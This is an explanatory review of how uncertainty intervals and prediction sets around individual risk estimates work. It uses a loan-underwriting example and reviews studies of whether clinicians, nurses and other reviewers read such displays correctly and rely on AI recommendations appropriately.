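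The formula is bad, but the problem behind it is real. Imrey and Dawid distinguish a person's "individualized" risk, the average risk of people with the same score, from their individual risk, which might differ from that average. Scoring tools estimate individualized risk, and more data makes the estimate more precise. If 13,000 of 100,000 offenders with a given score reoffended, the interval would be 12.8% to 13.2%. Such data contain no information about individual risk. As with Barber's two populations of borrowers, the records look the same whether everyone in a group has the same risk or some are certain to reoffend and the rest certain not to.

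Repeated observations can distinguish these possibilities. If ten people with migraines keep diaries for five months, and some have an attack every month while others have none, their risks clearly differ. Imrey and Dawid therefore accept individual risks for migraines and epileptic seizures. But a court can't repeatedly release the same offender to observe the outcomes, and a lender usually sees only one outcome per loan.

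In *Authors' reply*, Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007) conceded to earlier critics that their method was ad hoc. They argued that if the method is wrong, the margin of error for an individual is unknown or incalculable, which is no better for a tool that affects people's liberty. Imrey and Dawid answer that this standard would rule out every form of risk assessment, including a psychiatrist's judgment, because nobody can supply an interval for an individual. Courts can still reduce violence by distinguishing higher-risk groups from lower-risk ones. This convincingly answers the mathematical argument, but it doesn't show that any particular tool is good enough for court, and Imrey and Dawid take no position on that.

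Even the individualized risk isn't unique, because everyone belongs to many groups. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Barreñada and colleagues conclude from it that "truly individual risks do not exist". *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010) notes that valid models often give the same person very different risks. In *On Individual Risk* (2014), Dawid treats individual risks as meaningful only relative to a specified body of information, but finds the concept useful in practice despite its philosophical difficulties.

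The loan applicant's interval of 0.31 to 0.60 is for the default rate in a group defined by debt ratio and time in the job. A lender that also recorded savings might put the same applicant in a group with a default rate of 0.20 or 0.70. Both rates are outside the interval, but the interval would not be wrong, because it describes a different group.

This doesn't make the probabilities arbitrary. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) notes that data can prove a model wrong even though nobody can measure an individual's probability, because the model's average prediction for any large group should match the group's observed rate. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that the reference class problem is not really a problem, since people can choose a method that promises calibration on the groups they care about. That works for a lender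 that can name those groups and has enough data on each, but it helps less when an underwriter notices something unusual in one file.

### Why only the mean matters in a single choice

Suppose the lender earns $3,000 on a repaid loan and loses $7,000 on a default. If the probability of default is p, approving the loan is worth on average

3,000 × (1 − p) − 7,000 × p = 3,000 − 10,000p

dollars, and refusing it is worth nothing. The two are equal when p is 0.30, the lender's threshold. At 0.45, approval loses $1,500 on average.

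If the underwriter is unsure about p, the formula's average over all the possible values of p is 3,000 − 10,000 times the mean of p, because the formula is a straight line in p. The spread of those values does not affect this average. For example, one applicant's probability might be exactly 0.45, while another's is equally likely to be 0.25 or 0.65. Approving the second applicant gains $500 on average if the probability is 0.25 and loses $3,500 if it is 0.65, so the average loss is $1,500, the same as for the first applicant. Replacing dollars with utilities, to allow for a lender that especially dislikes losses, changes the threshold but not the argument.

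An interval that includes the threshold is therefore no reason to go against the estimate. Mossman and Sellke (2007) make this point about offenders in *Avoiding errors about ‘margins of error’*. When the threshold is inside the interval, a court might well decide differently if it knew the true rate, but it is still sensible to decide by which side of the threshold the estimate falls on.

Mossman illustrates the argument with two sisters who bet on pennies drawn from nine jars. A ticket pays $1 if the next penny comes from the Denver mint, and one sister names a price at which the other can buy or sell. The results of their 618 draws match the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide data, with jars standing for categories and Denver pennies for violent offenders. After 19 Denver pennies in 111 draws from the fourth jar, one sister is 95% sure that the jar's true proportion is between 16% and 24%.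 But she would be equally willing to buy or sell at a single price, $0.20. Her sister, who doesn't know that the proportion changes steadily from jar to jar, would set the price at $0.17.

The strongest argument against showing intervals to reviewers is that, if the displayed probability is the right mean, an interval can't improve the decision of an underwriter who has nothing to add and must decide now, but it could make the decision worse. The applicant from the previous section who has a debt ratio of 0.20 and has just started a job also has a probability of 0.45, with an interval of 0.28 to 0.63. An underwriter who approves anyone whose interval extends below 0.30 would approve this loan, at an average cost of $1,500. Communicating intervals can also cause problems. Riley and colleagues, who want developers to report intervals, acknowledge that a second layer of uncertainty may be an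 unnecessary complication for some patients and may make them anxious.

The argument applies to one decision at a time. A lender that makes 1,000 similar loans may have the same error in all 1,000 probabilities, in which case the losses won't average out. Its risk managers have good reason to look at the interval when they decide how many such loans to make.

### When the displayed probability isn't the mean

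Most regression software puts the best estimate of each coefficient into the formula and displays the result. This plug-in estimate may differ from the mean of the uncertainty distribution. For example, an applicant might have a plug-in estimate of 0.29 and a standard error of 0.9 in log-odds. Moving up one standard error raises the probability by 0.21, to 0.50, but moving down one lowers it by only 0.15, to 0.14. The mean probability over the whole distribution is 0.32. Using this mean instead of the plug-in estimate would change the recommendation from approval to refusal.

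In a medical example from Riley and colleagues, a man will have a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer is at least 0.05. The plug-in estimate of his risk is 0.051, which favors a biopsy. But the bootstrap distribution of his risk has a mean of 0.047 and a median of 0.043, so Riley and colleagues conclude that he should not have one. They consider the mean more accurate because it accounts for the uncertainty in the coefficients.

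The example shows that a decision close to a threshold can depend on how the developer summarizes the uncertainty, but it is less clear that 0.047 is the better number. As in the loan example, the conversion from log-odds should push the mean of a low probability above the plug-in estimate, but here the mean is below it. The refitted models must have tended to give this man lower risks than the original model did. A standard bootstrap correction is based on the assumption that the original estimate is too low by the same amount, and would raise it to 0.055. In either case, the solution is for the system to display a better single number, and neither the man nor his doctor needs to see an interval for that.

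### When the reviewer can get more information

The spread matters more if the underwriter can postpone the decision. Suppose the lender could buy data that would reveal the exact default rate among applicants with a debt ratio of 0.45 and 2 years in the job. The data would be useful only if the rate turned out to be below 0.30, because the lender would then approve a profitable loan that it would otherwise have refused. With a standard error of 0.3, a rate that low is very unlikely, and the data is worth about $3 for this loan. With a standard error of 0.9, the chance is about 24% and the data is worth about $210. The lender should refuse the applicant in both cases if it has to decide now, but with the larger standard error it may be worth waiting for the data.

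Riley and colleagues similarly suggest calculating how much of a patient's uncertainty distribution is on each side of the threshold, and considering further tests if the split is, say, 60% to 40%. Fanconi and colleagues, who studied cancer patients starting chemotherapy, proposed getting more information on anyone whose interval included the threshold of 0.2. These rules are easy to apply, but they don't account for the stakes. The 24% above would justify spending up to $210 on more information for a loan of this size, but only $21 for one a tenth as large.

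Further inquiries can be worthwhile even when the interval is narrow. Suppose the lender knows that the rate is exactly 0.45, and that checking savings would put the applicant in a group with a rate of 0.20 or 0.70, with equal chances. Half the time the check would lead to an approval worth $1,000 on average, so the check is worth $500 even though the interval has no width. Uncertainty that the interval leaves out can also change the decision. In the ovarian tumor experiment by Barreñada and colleagues, the threshold for recommending surgery was a risk of 0.1. With 10,000 training patients, an average of 1% of models disagreed with the majority decision for a patient when only the sample varied. When the modeling approach, measurements and hospital also varied, 11% disagreed.

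Hospitals can also use intervals to decide whether a model is ready for use. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, by Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), shows how to estimate the width of individual intervals before collecting the data. For a model of acute kidney injury developed on 795 patients, they expected an average width of 0.13 for white patients and 0.35 for Asian patients. The average probability of putting a patient on the wrong side of the threshold was 0.10 for white patients and 0.19 for Asian patients. A hospital could recruit more Asian patients before anyone uses the model.

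### When the reviewer has evidence of their own

Suppose the underwriter used to work for another lender and saw many applicants with similar debts and job histories. From that experience, they estimate the log-odds of default at −1.2, a probability of 0.23, with a standard error of 0.6. The model's estimate is −0.2. If the two estimates are independent, meaning that their errors are unrelated, the underwriter can combine them like the prior and the data in the Bayesian example, weighting each by one over its variance.

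Suppose the model's estimate is 0.45. If its standard error is 0.3, the model gets 80% of the weight and the combined log-odds are −0.4, or a probability of 0.40, so the underwriter should refuse. If its standard error is 0.9, the model gets 31% of the weight and the combined log-odds are −0.89, or a probability of 0.29, which is below the threshold, so the underwriter should approve. An underwriter who sees only the 0.45 can't tell which case applies.

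The second result is very close, however. The combined estimate still has a standard error of 0.5, and averaging over that uncertainty brings the probability up to 0.30, where the lender is practically indifferent. The case for approval becomes clearer if the model's standard error is 1.2:

| Standard error of the model | Share of weight on the model | Combined log-odds | Combined probability | Mean probability |
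|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | −0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 31% | −0.89 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 1.2 | 20% | −1.00 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The result depends heavily on the independence assumption, which fails if the underwriter sees the 0.45 before forming an opinion, or if both lenders' experience comes from the same economic boom. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.5 and the model's standard error is 0.3, the best weighting ignores the underwriter and the answer goes back to 0.45. The calculation also requires underwriters to know how accurate they are, and few have a record of that.

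This weighting is appropriate only when the model and the underwriter are estimating the same thing, not when the underwriter knows a fact the model lacks, such as the applicant's savings. With enough data, the model's standard error would approach zero, and an underwriter who used the weighting would end up ignoring the savings. The right method is to multiply the model's odds of default by the strength of the new evidence. A default probability of 0.45 gives odds of 0.45/0.55 = 0.82. If defaulters are 0.31 times as likely as repayers to have savings like the applicant's, the odds fall to 0.25, a probability of 0.20. Underwriters who see a narrow interval could easily conclude that the model has already accounted for everything in the file.

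### Prediction sets

When there are more than two possible answers, such as several skin conditions, developers sometimes show a set of answers instead of an interval. The usual method, split conformal prediction, works as follows:

1. Set aside n past cases that the model has not trained on. Give each a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. For 95% coverage, take the score at position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the cutoff.
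3. For a new case, calculate the same score for every possible answer and include all the answers that score no higher than the cutoff.

If the new case comes from the same population as the old ones, the set will include the correct answer at least 95% of the time on average. As with confidence intervals, this percentage describes the procedure, not the particular set on the screen. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) notes that some applied papers wrongly present this percentage as a measure of uncertainty about the individual case.

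Prediction sets are poorly suited to the loan decision. If the cutoff is 0.80, the set includes every outcome with a probability of at least 0.20. Applicants with probabilities of default of 0.25, 0.45 and 0.75 would all get the same set, "default or repay", although the lender should approve the first and refuse the others.

Hullman and colleagues compare prediction sets with calibrated probabilities for making decisions. A doctor who knows nothing beyond the model's inputs can find the best action by combining calibrated probabilities with how bad each mistake would be. (They add that automating the decision should work best in that situation, though a clinic may keep a doctor involved for liability reasons.) A set doesn't show which of its members is more likely, so the doctor has to judge that some other way.

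Hullman and colleagues give an example in which three possible states have prior probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and a 95% set contains only the last two. The states could be eczema, psoriasis and melanoma, for a doctor who should refer the patient urgently if the probability of melanoma is at least 0.40. Hullman and colleagues describe several ways people might use the set. A doctor who divides 95% between psoriasis and melanoma in proportion to their priors gets 0.32 for melanoma and doesn't refer. One who treats the two as equally likely gets 0.50 and refers. A cautious doctor who prepares for the worst condition in the set also refers. Kiyani and colleagues proved that this last strategy is optimal for someone who wants the best worst-case result, but a clinic that followed it for every patient might overwhelm its specialists.

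A doctor with access to past sets and diagnoses could look up how often patients with this set had melanoma. But someone who knew exactly how symptoms relate to diagnoses would learn nothing from the set. Sets are therefore useful only to people with incomplete knowledge, and how useful they are depends on what those people don't know.

The difficulty grows when the doctor knows something the model doesn't. Calibrated probabilities also reflect only the model's inputs, so a doctor who follows them exactly may waste better information, but they do provide a starting point. Suppose the patient mentions that the mark has changed shape, which the photo can't show and which is three times as likely with melanoma as with psoriasis. If the model gave psoriasis 0.60 and melanoma 0.36, the odds of melanoma against psoriasis rise from 0.6 to 1.8, and the doctor should refer. If it gave them 0.90 and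 0.06, the odds rise from 0.07 to only 0.2, and referral isn't justified. Both pairs of probabilities can produce the same set, so no rule based only on the set and the patient's remark can be right in both cases. This is why Hullman and colleagues call the best use of a set underdefined.

The correct condition can also be missing from the set, especially if it is rare. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) tested standard 90% sets on photos of 1,081 plant species. The sets contained 1.57 species on average, but for 421 species they included the right answer less than half the time. Sets designed to cover every species equally well fixed this, but they contained 780 species on average. In the paper's simulations, an expert who recognizes the right species whenever it is on the list did well even with very long lists, while someone who picks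 from the list at random needed short ones. A compromise method kept the average at 2.57 species and reduced the number of poorly covered species from 421 to 180. An expert who used such a system to rule out rare possibilities would still risk excluding the right answer when it was one of those 180.

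## How are intervals displayed, and do experts read them correctly?

An uncertainty interval helps the underwriter only if they read it correctly, which depends partly on how the screen shows it. Software can present the applicant's interval of 0.31 to 0.60 as text, a line, a shaded area, a set of dots or a sentence about 100 people, and each format makes different things easy to see.

### Five formats for the same interval

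The simplest format is a written range, such as "0.45 (95% interval 0.31 to 0.60)". It is exact, compact and easy to store in a record. The CRASH tool for brain injuries uses this format. But the underwriter has to mentally compare the range with the threshold of 0.30, and the text doesn't show that the data support values near 0.45 better than values near the ends.

The applicant's 95% interval can be drawn as an error bar, a line from 0.31 to 0.60 with a mark at the estimate of 0.45. If the screen also marks the threshold, the underwriter can see immediately that the whole bar is above it. The bar needs a label because error bars can show different ranges for the same estimate. A bar of one standard error each way runs from 0.38 to 0.52, and a 99% bar runs from 0.27 to 0.64. Only the 99% bar crosses the threshold. Harris, Bench and colleagues (2026), in *Good Practice Guide for quantifying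 uncertainties for machine learning models*, say the label must also be accurate. A clinician who sees a bar marked 95% that really covers 80% will be too confident. Riley and colleagues draw a box for the middle 50% of the distribution on top of the 95% bar, to show which values the evidence supports most. The applicant's box would run from 0.40 to 0.50.

A shaded band shows how the interval changes along a curve. The lender could plot the probability of default against debt for people with 2 years in the job. The band would run from 0.23 to 0.50 at a debt ratio of 0.35, and from 0.31 to 0.60 at 0.45. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) describes a medical tool, DITTO, that overlays a shaded area on a patient's predicted survival over time. To judge uncertainty from a band, the reader has to look at its vertical width and ignore how high it sits on the chart. The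 width can also mislead, because the probability scale squeezes values near 0 and 1 together. At a debt ratio of 1.0, the band runs from 0.75 to 0.95 and looks narrower than at 0.45, although the standard error in log-odds is half again as large.

A quantile dot plot replaces the interval with, say, 20 dots, each marking an equally likely value of the probability. It requires a full distribution, such as a Bayesian posterior. If the applicant's log-odds have a normal distribution with a mean of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the dots run from 0.31 to 0.60, bunch together around 0.45, and are all above the threshold. With a standard deviation of 0.9, five of the 20 would be below it, so the underwriter could estimate the chance that the probability is below the threshold, about 25%, by counting dots. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen, 2026) lists these plots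 among the effective ways to show numerical uncertainty. However, an underwriter could mistake the dots for 20 past borrowers.

The last format is a frequency sentence: "Between 31 and 60 of 100 such applicants would default." Riley and colleagues suggest similar wording for the recurrence of breast cancer. The sentence shows that the interval describes a group, but it also sounds like a forecast for the next 100 applicants. Even if the true probability were 0.45, the number of defaults in a group of 100 would vary, with a standard deviation of about 5. Combining this variation with the uncertainty about the probability gives a 95% range of roughly 28 to 63 for the next 100 applicants. A lender that read the sentence as a forecast might conclude from 62 defaults that the interval was wrong.

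### How researchers and clinicians misread intervals

Training in statistics does not prevent mistakes. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how students, researchers and professionals interpret statistical results. In studies of American medical residents, plastic surgery residents and nursing faculty, between 12% and 46% of participants answered questions about confidence intervals correctly.

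The best-known test is a 2014 survey by Hoekstra and colleagues. They told 562 Dutch students and researchers that a professor had found a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.4 for a mean, and asked which of six statements followed. None did, but only about 2% of respondents rejected all six. Experience made almost no difference. Kalinowski and colleagues note in *A Cross-Sectional Analysis of Students’ Intuitions When Interpreting CIs* that respondents endorsed three of the statements on average.

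Critics have disputed what the survey measured. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2016), in *The Interpretation of Scholars' Interpretations of Confidence Intervals*, argue that some of the statements can be read as correct, and that the design may have produced the result because respondents had no correct statements to choose. When they repeated the survey with two correct statements added, about 50–80% of first-year students still endorsed each of the original ones. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, reply to other critics that the alternative readings only restate the definition of a confidence interval, and that nothing in the data suggests respondents had them in mind.

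One of the six statements was that the true mean has a 95% probability of lying inside the interval. This is the most disputed error, but it may be the least harmful for an underwriter. It confuses a confidence interval with a Bayesian credible interval, and the two are nearly the same when there is plenty of data and the prior is weak. Other misreadings are more likely to affect decisions.

One mistake is to treat overlapping intervals as evidence that two cases don't differ. In 2005 Belia and colleagues asked 473 researchers who had published in psychology, neuroscience and medicine to adjust pairs of intervals on a graph until the difference was just statistically significant, and the researchers made systematic errors. Two 95% intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant, and the overlap can be very large when both estimates come from the same model. For example, suppose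 two applicants have both been in the job for 2 years, but one has a debt ratio of 0.45 and the other 0.35. Their intervals are 0.31 to 0.60 and 0.23 to 0.50. Because the two estimates use the same coefficients, they share most of their error, and their log-odds differ by 0.4 with a standard error of only 0.06. If the formula is right, the first applicant is almost certainly riskier.

People also overestimate how often a repeat study's result will fall inside the original interval. In 2004 Cumming and colleagues studied 263 published researchers and found a belief that about 95% of repeat studies would give a mean inside the original 95% interval. The correct figure is about 83%, because the repeat has its own sampling error. The standard error of the difference between the two means is √2 times that of either mean, so the interval extends only 1.96/√2 = 1.39 of those larger standard errors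 on each side. A lender that rebuilt its model from an equally large new sample should therefore expect an estimate outside 0.31–0.60 about one time in six, even if nothing has changed.

A similar mistake is to read the interval as a range of outcomes. The applicant will either repay or default, so the outcome will be 0 or 1, and neither is between 0.31 and 0.60. The confusion is understandable because a weather forecast may use an identical band to show the likely range of tomorrow's wind speed.

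Some readers treat every value inside an interval as equally likely. For the applicant, the range from 0.40 to 0.50 covers about 35% of the interval's width but holds 50% of the probability under the normal distribution used for the dot plot. Evidence on how often people make this mistake is limited. According to Lytsy and colleagues, Kalinowski and colleagues found that students held several competing misconceptions about how likely values inside and outside an interval are.

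Better evidence that people read a wider interval as a sign of greater danger comes from lay participants. Fygenson and colleagues ran three experiments in which a total of 923 people decided whether to cut the power to an area at risk of wildfire, based on a wind forecast with a shaded band. They cite earlier experiments with a similar task, in which people chose more cautiously with a 95% band than with a 50% band. One explanation is that people act whenever the band crosses the danger line. When the top of a 50% band reaches the line, the chance of dangerous wind is 25%, but with a 95% band it is only 2.5%. Under the payments in the new experiments, cutting the power was worthwhile once the chance passed 35%. Cutting it whenever the band crosses the line therefore works fairly well with a 50% band but is much too cautious with a 95% band.

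The same habit would be a mistake for loans, even with a 50% interval, because only the mean probability matters for a single loan. An underwriter who refuses everyone whose interval extends past 0.30 will turn away some profitable borrowers.

Intervals have some advantages over significance tests. Lytsy and colleagues describe work by Fidler in which 39% of students took a non-significant test result to mean "no effect", compared with 13% when the same kind of result appeared as an interval. The benefit depends on how people use the interval. Coulson and colleagues showed 330 published researchers the results of two similar studies, only one of which was statistically significant. Among those who saw intervals, 94.7% of the researchers who didn't mention significance recognized that the results were similar, compared with 40.0% of those who did. An underwriter who checks only whether 0.30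 is inside the interval is also using it as a yes-or-no test.

### Intervals in nurse scheduling

Most of these studies used abstract questions about research results. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested intervals with people who might use them at work. They recruited 16 staff at a hospital. Twelve were ward managers or their assistants, who planned shifts, and four were registered nurses. Their prototype forecast patients' care needs and unplanned staff absences over the next 30 days, for each early, late and night shift.

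Every participant used three versions of the forecast screen. The first showed only a forecast line. The second added a shaded 95% interval and an information button, which opened a note explaining that a wider area meant a more uncertain forecast. The third also let participants compare the previous month's forecasts with what actually happened. Half the staff started with the first version and half with the second, and everyone used the third last.

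Participants then had to identify particular days in an eleven-day period. Rollwagen and colleagues scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of chosen days that were correct with the share of correct days that the participant found. A perfect score is 1. They also asked participants to rate their confidence in their decisions on a seven-point scale.

| | No intervals | Intervals | Intervals and past forecasts |
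|---|---|---|---|
| Days needing action (F1) | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Lowest care needs (F1) | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Highest absences (F1) | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Least uncertain care needs (F1) | – | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Most uncertain absences (F1) | – | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Decision confidence (1–7) | 5.00 | 3.94 | 4.44 |

The screen highlighted the days that needed action, and staff found them almost perfectly with every version. They were much worse at identifying the most and least uncertain days. Many looked for the highest or lowest point of the shaded area instead of comparing its width from day to day. One participant chose a day as the most uncertain "because the forecast uncertainty indicates a peak there". Others could not tell the interval from the forecast itself. The explanatory note did not solve the problem, even for people who had read it.

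Adding past forecasts may have helped participants find the most uncertain absence days. The share they found rose from 0.44 to 0.75, the only statistically significant difference in accuracy. But everyone saw the version with past forecasts last, so practice could also explain the improvement. Scores on the other question about uncertainty fell.

The drop in confidence from 5.00 to 3.94 was statistically significant. Lower confidence could be a sensible response to an uncertain forecast, but people who misread the intervals can't have adjusted it on the right days. Confidence also had no significant relationship with accuracy. Adding past forecasts raised average confidence to 4.44, which did not differ significantly from either of the other versions.

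Even participants who broadly understood the intervals often didn't know how to use them. One asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty??" Another suggested scheduling spare staff on days when absences were hard to predict. Nine of the 16 wanted explanations of the forecasts, such as why the system had picked out a particular day. Of 44 comments about the intervals or the note, 23 were negative and five were positive.

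In a second task, participants accepted or declined six suggested changes to a shift plan, once with short explanations and once without. They mostly liked the explanations, but their confidence and the number of suggestions they accepted barely changed (an average of 4.50 with explanations and 4.44 without). Eye tracking showed that participants spent a larger share of their time looking at the advice, and a smaller share looking at the plan, when they had explanations.

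Rollwagen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't conclude much from a study of 16 people at one hospital, and that they tested only one format. Earlier research had found that people could understand prediction intervals without explanation. Rollwagen and colleagues also drew their intervals by hand to suit the questions, instead of calculating the uncertainty. The intervals were ranges for quantities, such as the number of absent staff, so it was correct to read them as ranges of outcomes. An interval around a probability could be harder to understand because it adds a second layer of uncertainty. On the other hand, a single error bar for a loan applicant has no neighboring peaks to distract the underwriter.

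### What clinicians say they want

Clinicians often ask for an indication of uncertainty. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care units about a tool that predicts when patients will deteriorate. Six of the 14 wanted to know how certain a prediction was or whether it might be biased. One doctor asked for "shades of confidence", perhaps with confidence intervals. A participant quoted in *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* compared this to consulting colleagues, who say how confident they are when they give an opinion.

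They also want displays that are quick to read. Half of the people Rahman and colleagues interviewed asked for simple, concise and optional explanations. Five wanted clear graphics with little text, and three suggested color coding, such as traffic-light colors. Colors are quick to read, but the same color could mean either a high risk or an uncertain estimate, so a tool that used color for both would need to distinguish them.

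Some clinicians can make sense of richer graphics. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed five clinical psychologists at a Danish online clinic as they used a model that recommends one of four treatments. The screen showed a violin plot for each treatment, which is thickest at the best-supported probabilities. The researchers defined "confidence" as the probability and "uncertainty" as the width of the distribution. The psychologists often mixed up the two words but understood the plots. One noticed that the model's predictions were less certain for social phobia, and another would refer a case to the team if the shapes overlapped too much. But one who focused on the "fat bit" of the plot couldn't say whether it was wide or narrow. The interviews didn't include a scored test like the one for the nurse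 schedulers, so we can't tell how often the psychologists read the plots correctly.

High ratings do not show that clinicians understand an interval. In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Smart Home System to Detect Urinary Tract Infection Flare-Ups*, Ugwu, Fritz and colleagues (2025) surveyed 42 nurses about a system that uses motion and door sensors in older people's homes to detect infections. The nurses rated three displays for clarity, trustworthiness and usefulness. Opinions on a plain prediction were mixed. Most nurses disliked intervals based on how much predictions varied across the trees in a random forest, while most liked intervals from the researchers' own method, an adaptation of conformal prediction.

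The preferred intervals were also much narrower, averaging 0.20 wide compared with 0.60. The survey therefore can't show whether nurses preferred the method or predictions that looked more certain. One nurse commented that a smaller range would make them "more inclined to use this as a diagnostic tool". Another wanted the marker at the far left or right when the system was 100% certain, which suggests that they read its position as a sign of certainty. Ugwu and colleagues didn't test whether nurses could interpret the plots.

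The narrow intervals may also have been wrong. Their 90% guarantee is that the interval will contain 0.75 if the patient has an infection and 0.25 if not, rather than the probability of infection. An interval 0.20 wide can contain only one of those values, and 28% of the system's definite answers were wrong, so most of its intervals were probably too narrow to meet the 90% target. Another nurse asked for outcome data, which would have helped to reveal this problem.

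## Does showing uncertainty help reviewers rely on the AI appropriately?

Reviewers who read an interval correctly can still accept a wrong recommendation, so comprehension tests can't show whether the display improves decisions. A direct test would give some reviewers a recommendation alone and others the same recommendation with its uncertainty, then compare how often each group accepted right and wrong recommendations. Researchers have rarely done this with professionals. The nurse-scheduling experiment did compare forecasts with and without intervals; confidence was lower with intervals, but accuracy was no better.

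Results also depend on whether the screen shows a confidence score, an interval or distribution, or a verbal label such as "strong evidence", so findings about one display may not apply to the others.

### Emergency physicians and a 95% interval

The experiment closest to the underwriter's situation comes from emergency medicine in South Korea. In *Development of an artificial intelligence bacteremia prediction model*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2023) built a model that estimates a patient's probability of having bacteria in the bloodstream. Blood cultures can confirm this, but they usually take more than a day, and doctors order many that turn out to be unnecessary. The researchers used a threshold of 5%, below which a doctor might reasonably skip the culture.

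Twenty emergency physicians each read the records of 100 past patients. For each patient, they chose one of five risk bands, from 0–5% to 50–100%, and rated their confidence. They then saw the model's probability with a 95% interval, along with a bar chart of the inputs that had influenced it, and rated the risk again.

| | Physicians before | Physicians after | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.639 | 0.703 | 0.770 |
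| Infected patients rated above 5% | 83.9% | 90.4% | 93.3% |
| Uninfected patients rated below 5% | 30.9% | 31.0% | 33.2% |

The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen infected patient gets a higher risk rating than a randomly chosen uninfected one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Of the 1,000 patients in the experiment, 120 were infected, so the improvement in the second row amounts to identifying about eight more infected patients with no increase in false alarms.

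This is a useful gain, but we can't tell how much of it came from the interval, because no group saw the probability without one. The bar chart or a second look at the record could also have helped. The physicians would have done even better if they had adopted the model's estimates unchanged. That comparison is a little unfair, because they worked from the same records as the model and couldn't examine the patients. Choi and colleagues cite another study in which physicians who also had scans and laboratory results reached an AUC of 0.79, though with different patients.

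The physicians improved more on patients about whom the model was certain, but this doesn't establish that they used the intervals well. The researchers classed the model as uncertain about a patient if its interval included the 5% threshold. For the 585 patients about whom it was certain, the physicians' AUC rose from 0.649 to 0.710. For the other 415, it went from 0.567 to 0.593, a difference that could be due to chance. Perhaps the physicians gave the model less weight when its interval included the threshold. But the model's own AUC was much lower for those patients, at 0.616 compared with 0.794, so physicians who ignored the intervals and always moved toward the model's estimate would have produced much the same pattern.

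The model's score is also lower partly because most intervals that include 5% belong to patients whose estimates are fairly close to 5%, and patients with nearly equal estimates are hard to rank.

Choi and colleagues give the example of a patient with a probability of 0.08 and an interval of 0.03 to 0.13. They call this prediction uncertain, whereas a system showing only the 0.08 would recommend a culture. But as in the loan example, the interval gives a doctor who has to decide now no reason to go against the recommendation based on the 0.08.

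The physicians gave an average rating of 4.1 out of 5 to the statement that intervals made the model more trustworthy, the same as for the explanations. These ratings measure trust. The experiment's accuracy figures are better evidence of whether the physicians relied on the model appropriately, but they don't show how often the physicians adopted wrong estimates.

### Dermatologists and a verbal label

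In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) tested a verbal label for uncertainty on 116 clinicians, nearly all of them dermatologists. Each clinician judged a set of 15 skin images three times, at least two weeks apart. They worked alone the first time, and the second time they saw the AI's diagnosis, either melanoma or a harmless mole. The third time, they also saw which visual features the AI had detected, where these were in the image, and whether there was "strong evidence" or only "some evidence" of them.

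The wording made no visible difference to trust. On a ten-point scale, clinicians rated their trust at an average of 6.95 for diagnoses with strong evidence and 6.96 for the rest. Their confidence in their own diagnoses showed a small but statistically significant difference, at 7.82 and 7.69. But the gap between the same two groups of images was already 0.07 in the second round, before anyone saw a label, so the label can explain only about 0.06 points of the difference.

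Trust might have stayed the same because the label described the AI's confidence in a visual feature. The AI diagnosed melanoma when it detected at least two melanoma features, so strong evidence of one feature does not imply a high probability that the diagnosis is right. Dermatologists can also check the image for the feature themselves.

Clinicians' accuracy rose from 66.2% without AI to 72.3% with the AI's diagnosis. Adding the features and labels brought it to 73.2%, a further change that could easily be due to chance. Chanda and colleagues also measured overreliance. When the AI was wrong, clinicians agreed with it 63.0% of the time when they saw only its diagnosis and 67.9% when they also saw the features and labels. This increase could be due to chance too, but a display meant to help people catch errors should reduce this agreement.

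These figures combine both labels, so they don't show whether clinicians overrode a wrong diagnosis more often when the evidence was weaker, which is the main effect such a label should have. Everyone also got the labels and explanations together in the same round, so their effects can't be separated from each other or from the effect of practice.

### Physicians and an uncertainty heatmap

For images, developers can show a separate uncertainty score for each pixel. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, trained a model to outline infected areas on MRI scans of the spine. They ran it repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off, then made a heatmap that colored each pixel by how uncertain the combined predictions were.

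Nine physicians reviewed 30 of the AI's outlines, half of them with the heatmap and half without. Average trust was 3.8 out of 5 with the heatmap and 3.2 without it, and reviews took an average of 38.6 seconds with it and 45.2 seconds without it. Trust increased most among the three residents, from 2.8 to 3.7, but three people are too few to say much about the effect of seniority.

A helpful heatmap would raise physicians' trust in good outlines and lower it in poor ones. Duan and colleagues chose ten good outlines, ten middling ones and ten poor ones, but they break trust down by the physicians' seniority and not by outline quality. That makes it hard to call the increase in trust an improvement. The faster reviews are also hard to interpret, because saving seven seconds is efficient on a good outline but may mean missing an error on a bad one.

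Another reason for doubt is that the physicians rated the outlines' quality at 3.7 with the heatmap and 3.4 without it, even though the same model drew both sets and the heatmap didn't improve them. Perhaps the physicians had been too harsh before, but the heatmap may also have made the outlines look more professional.

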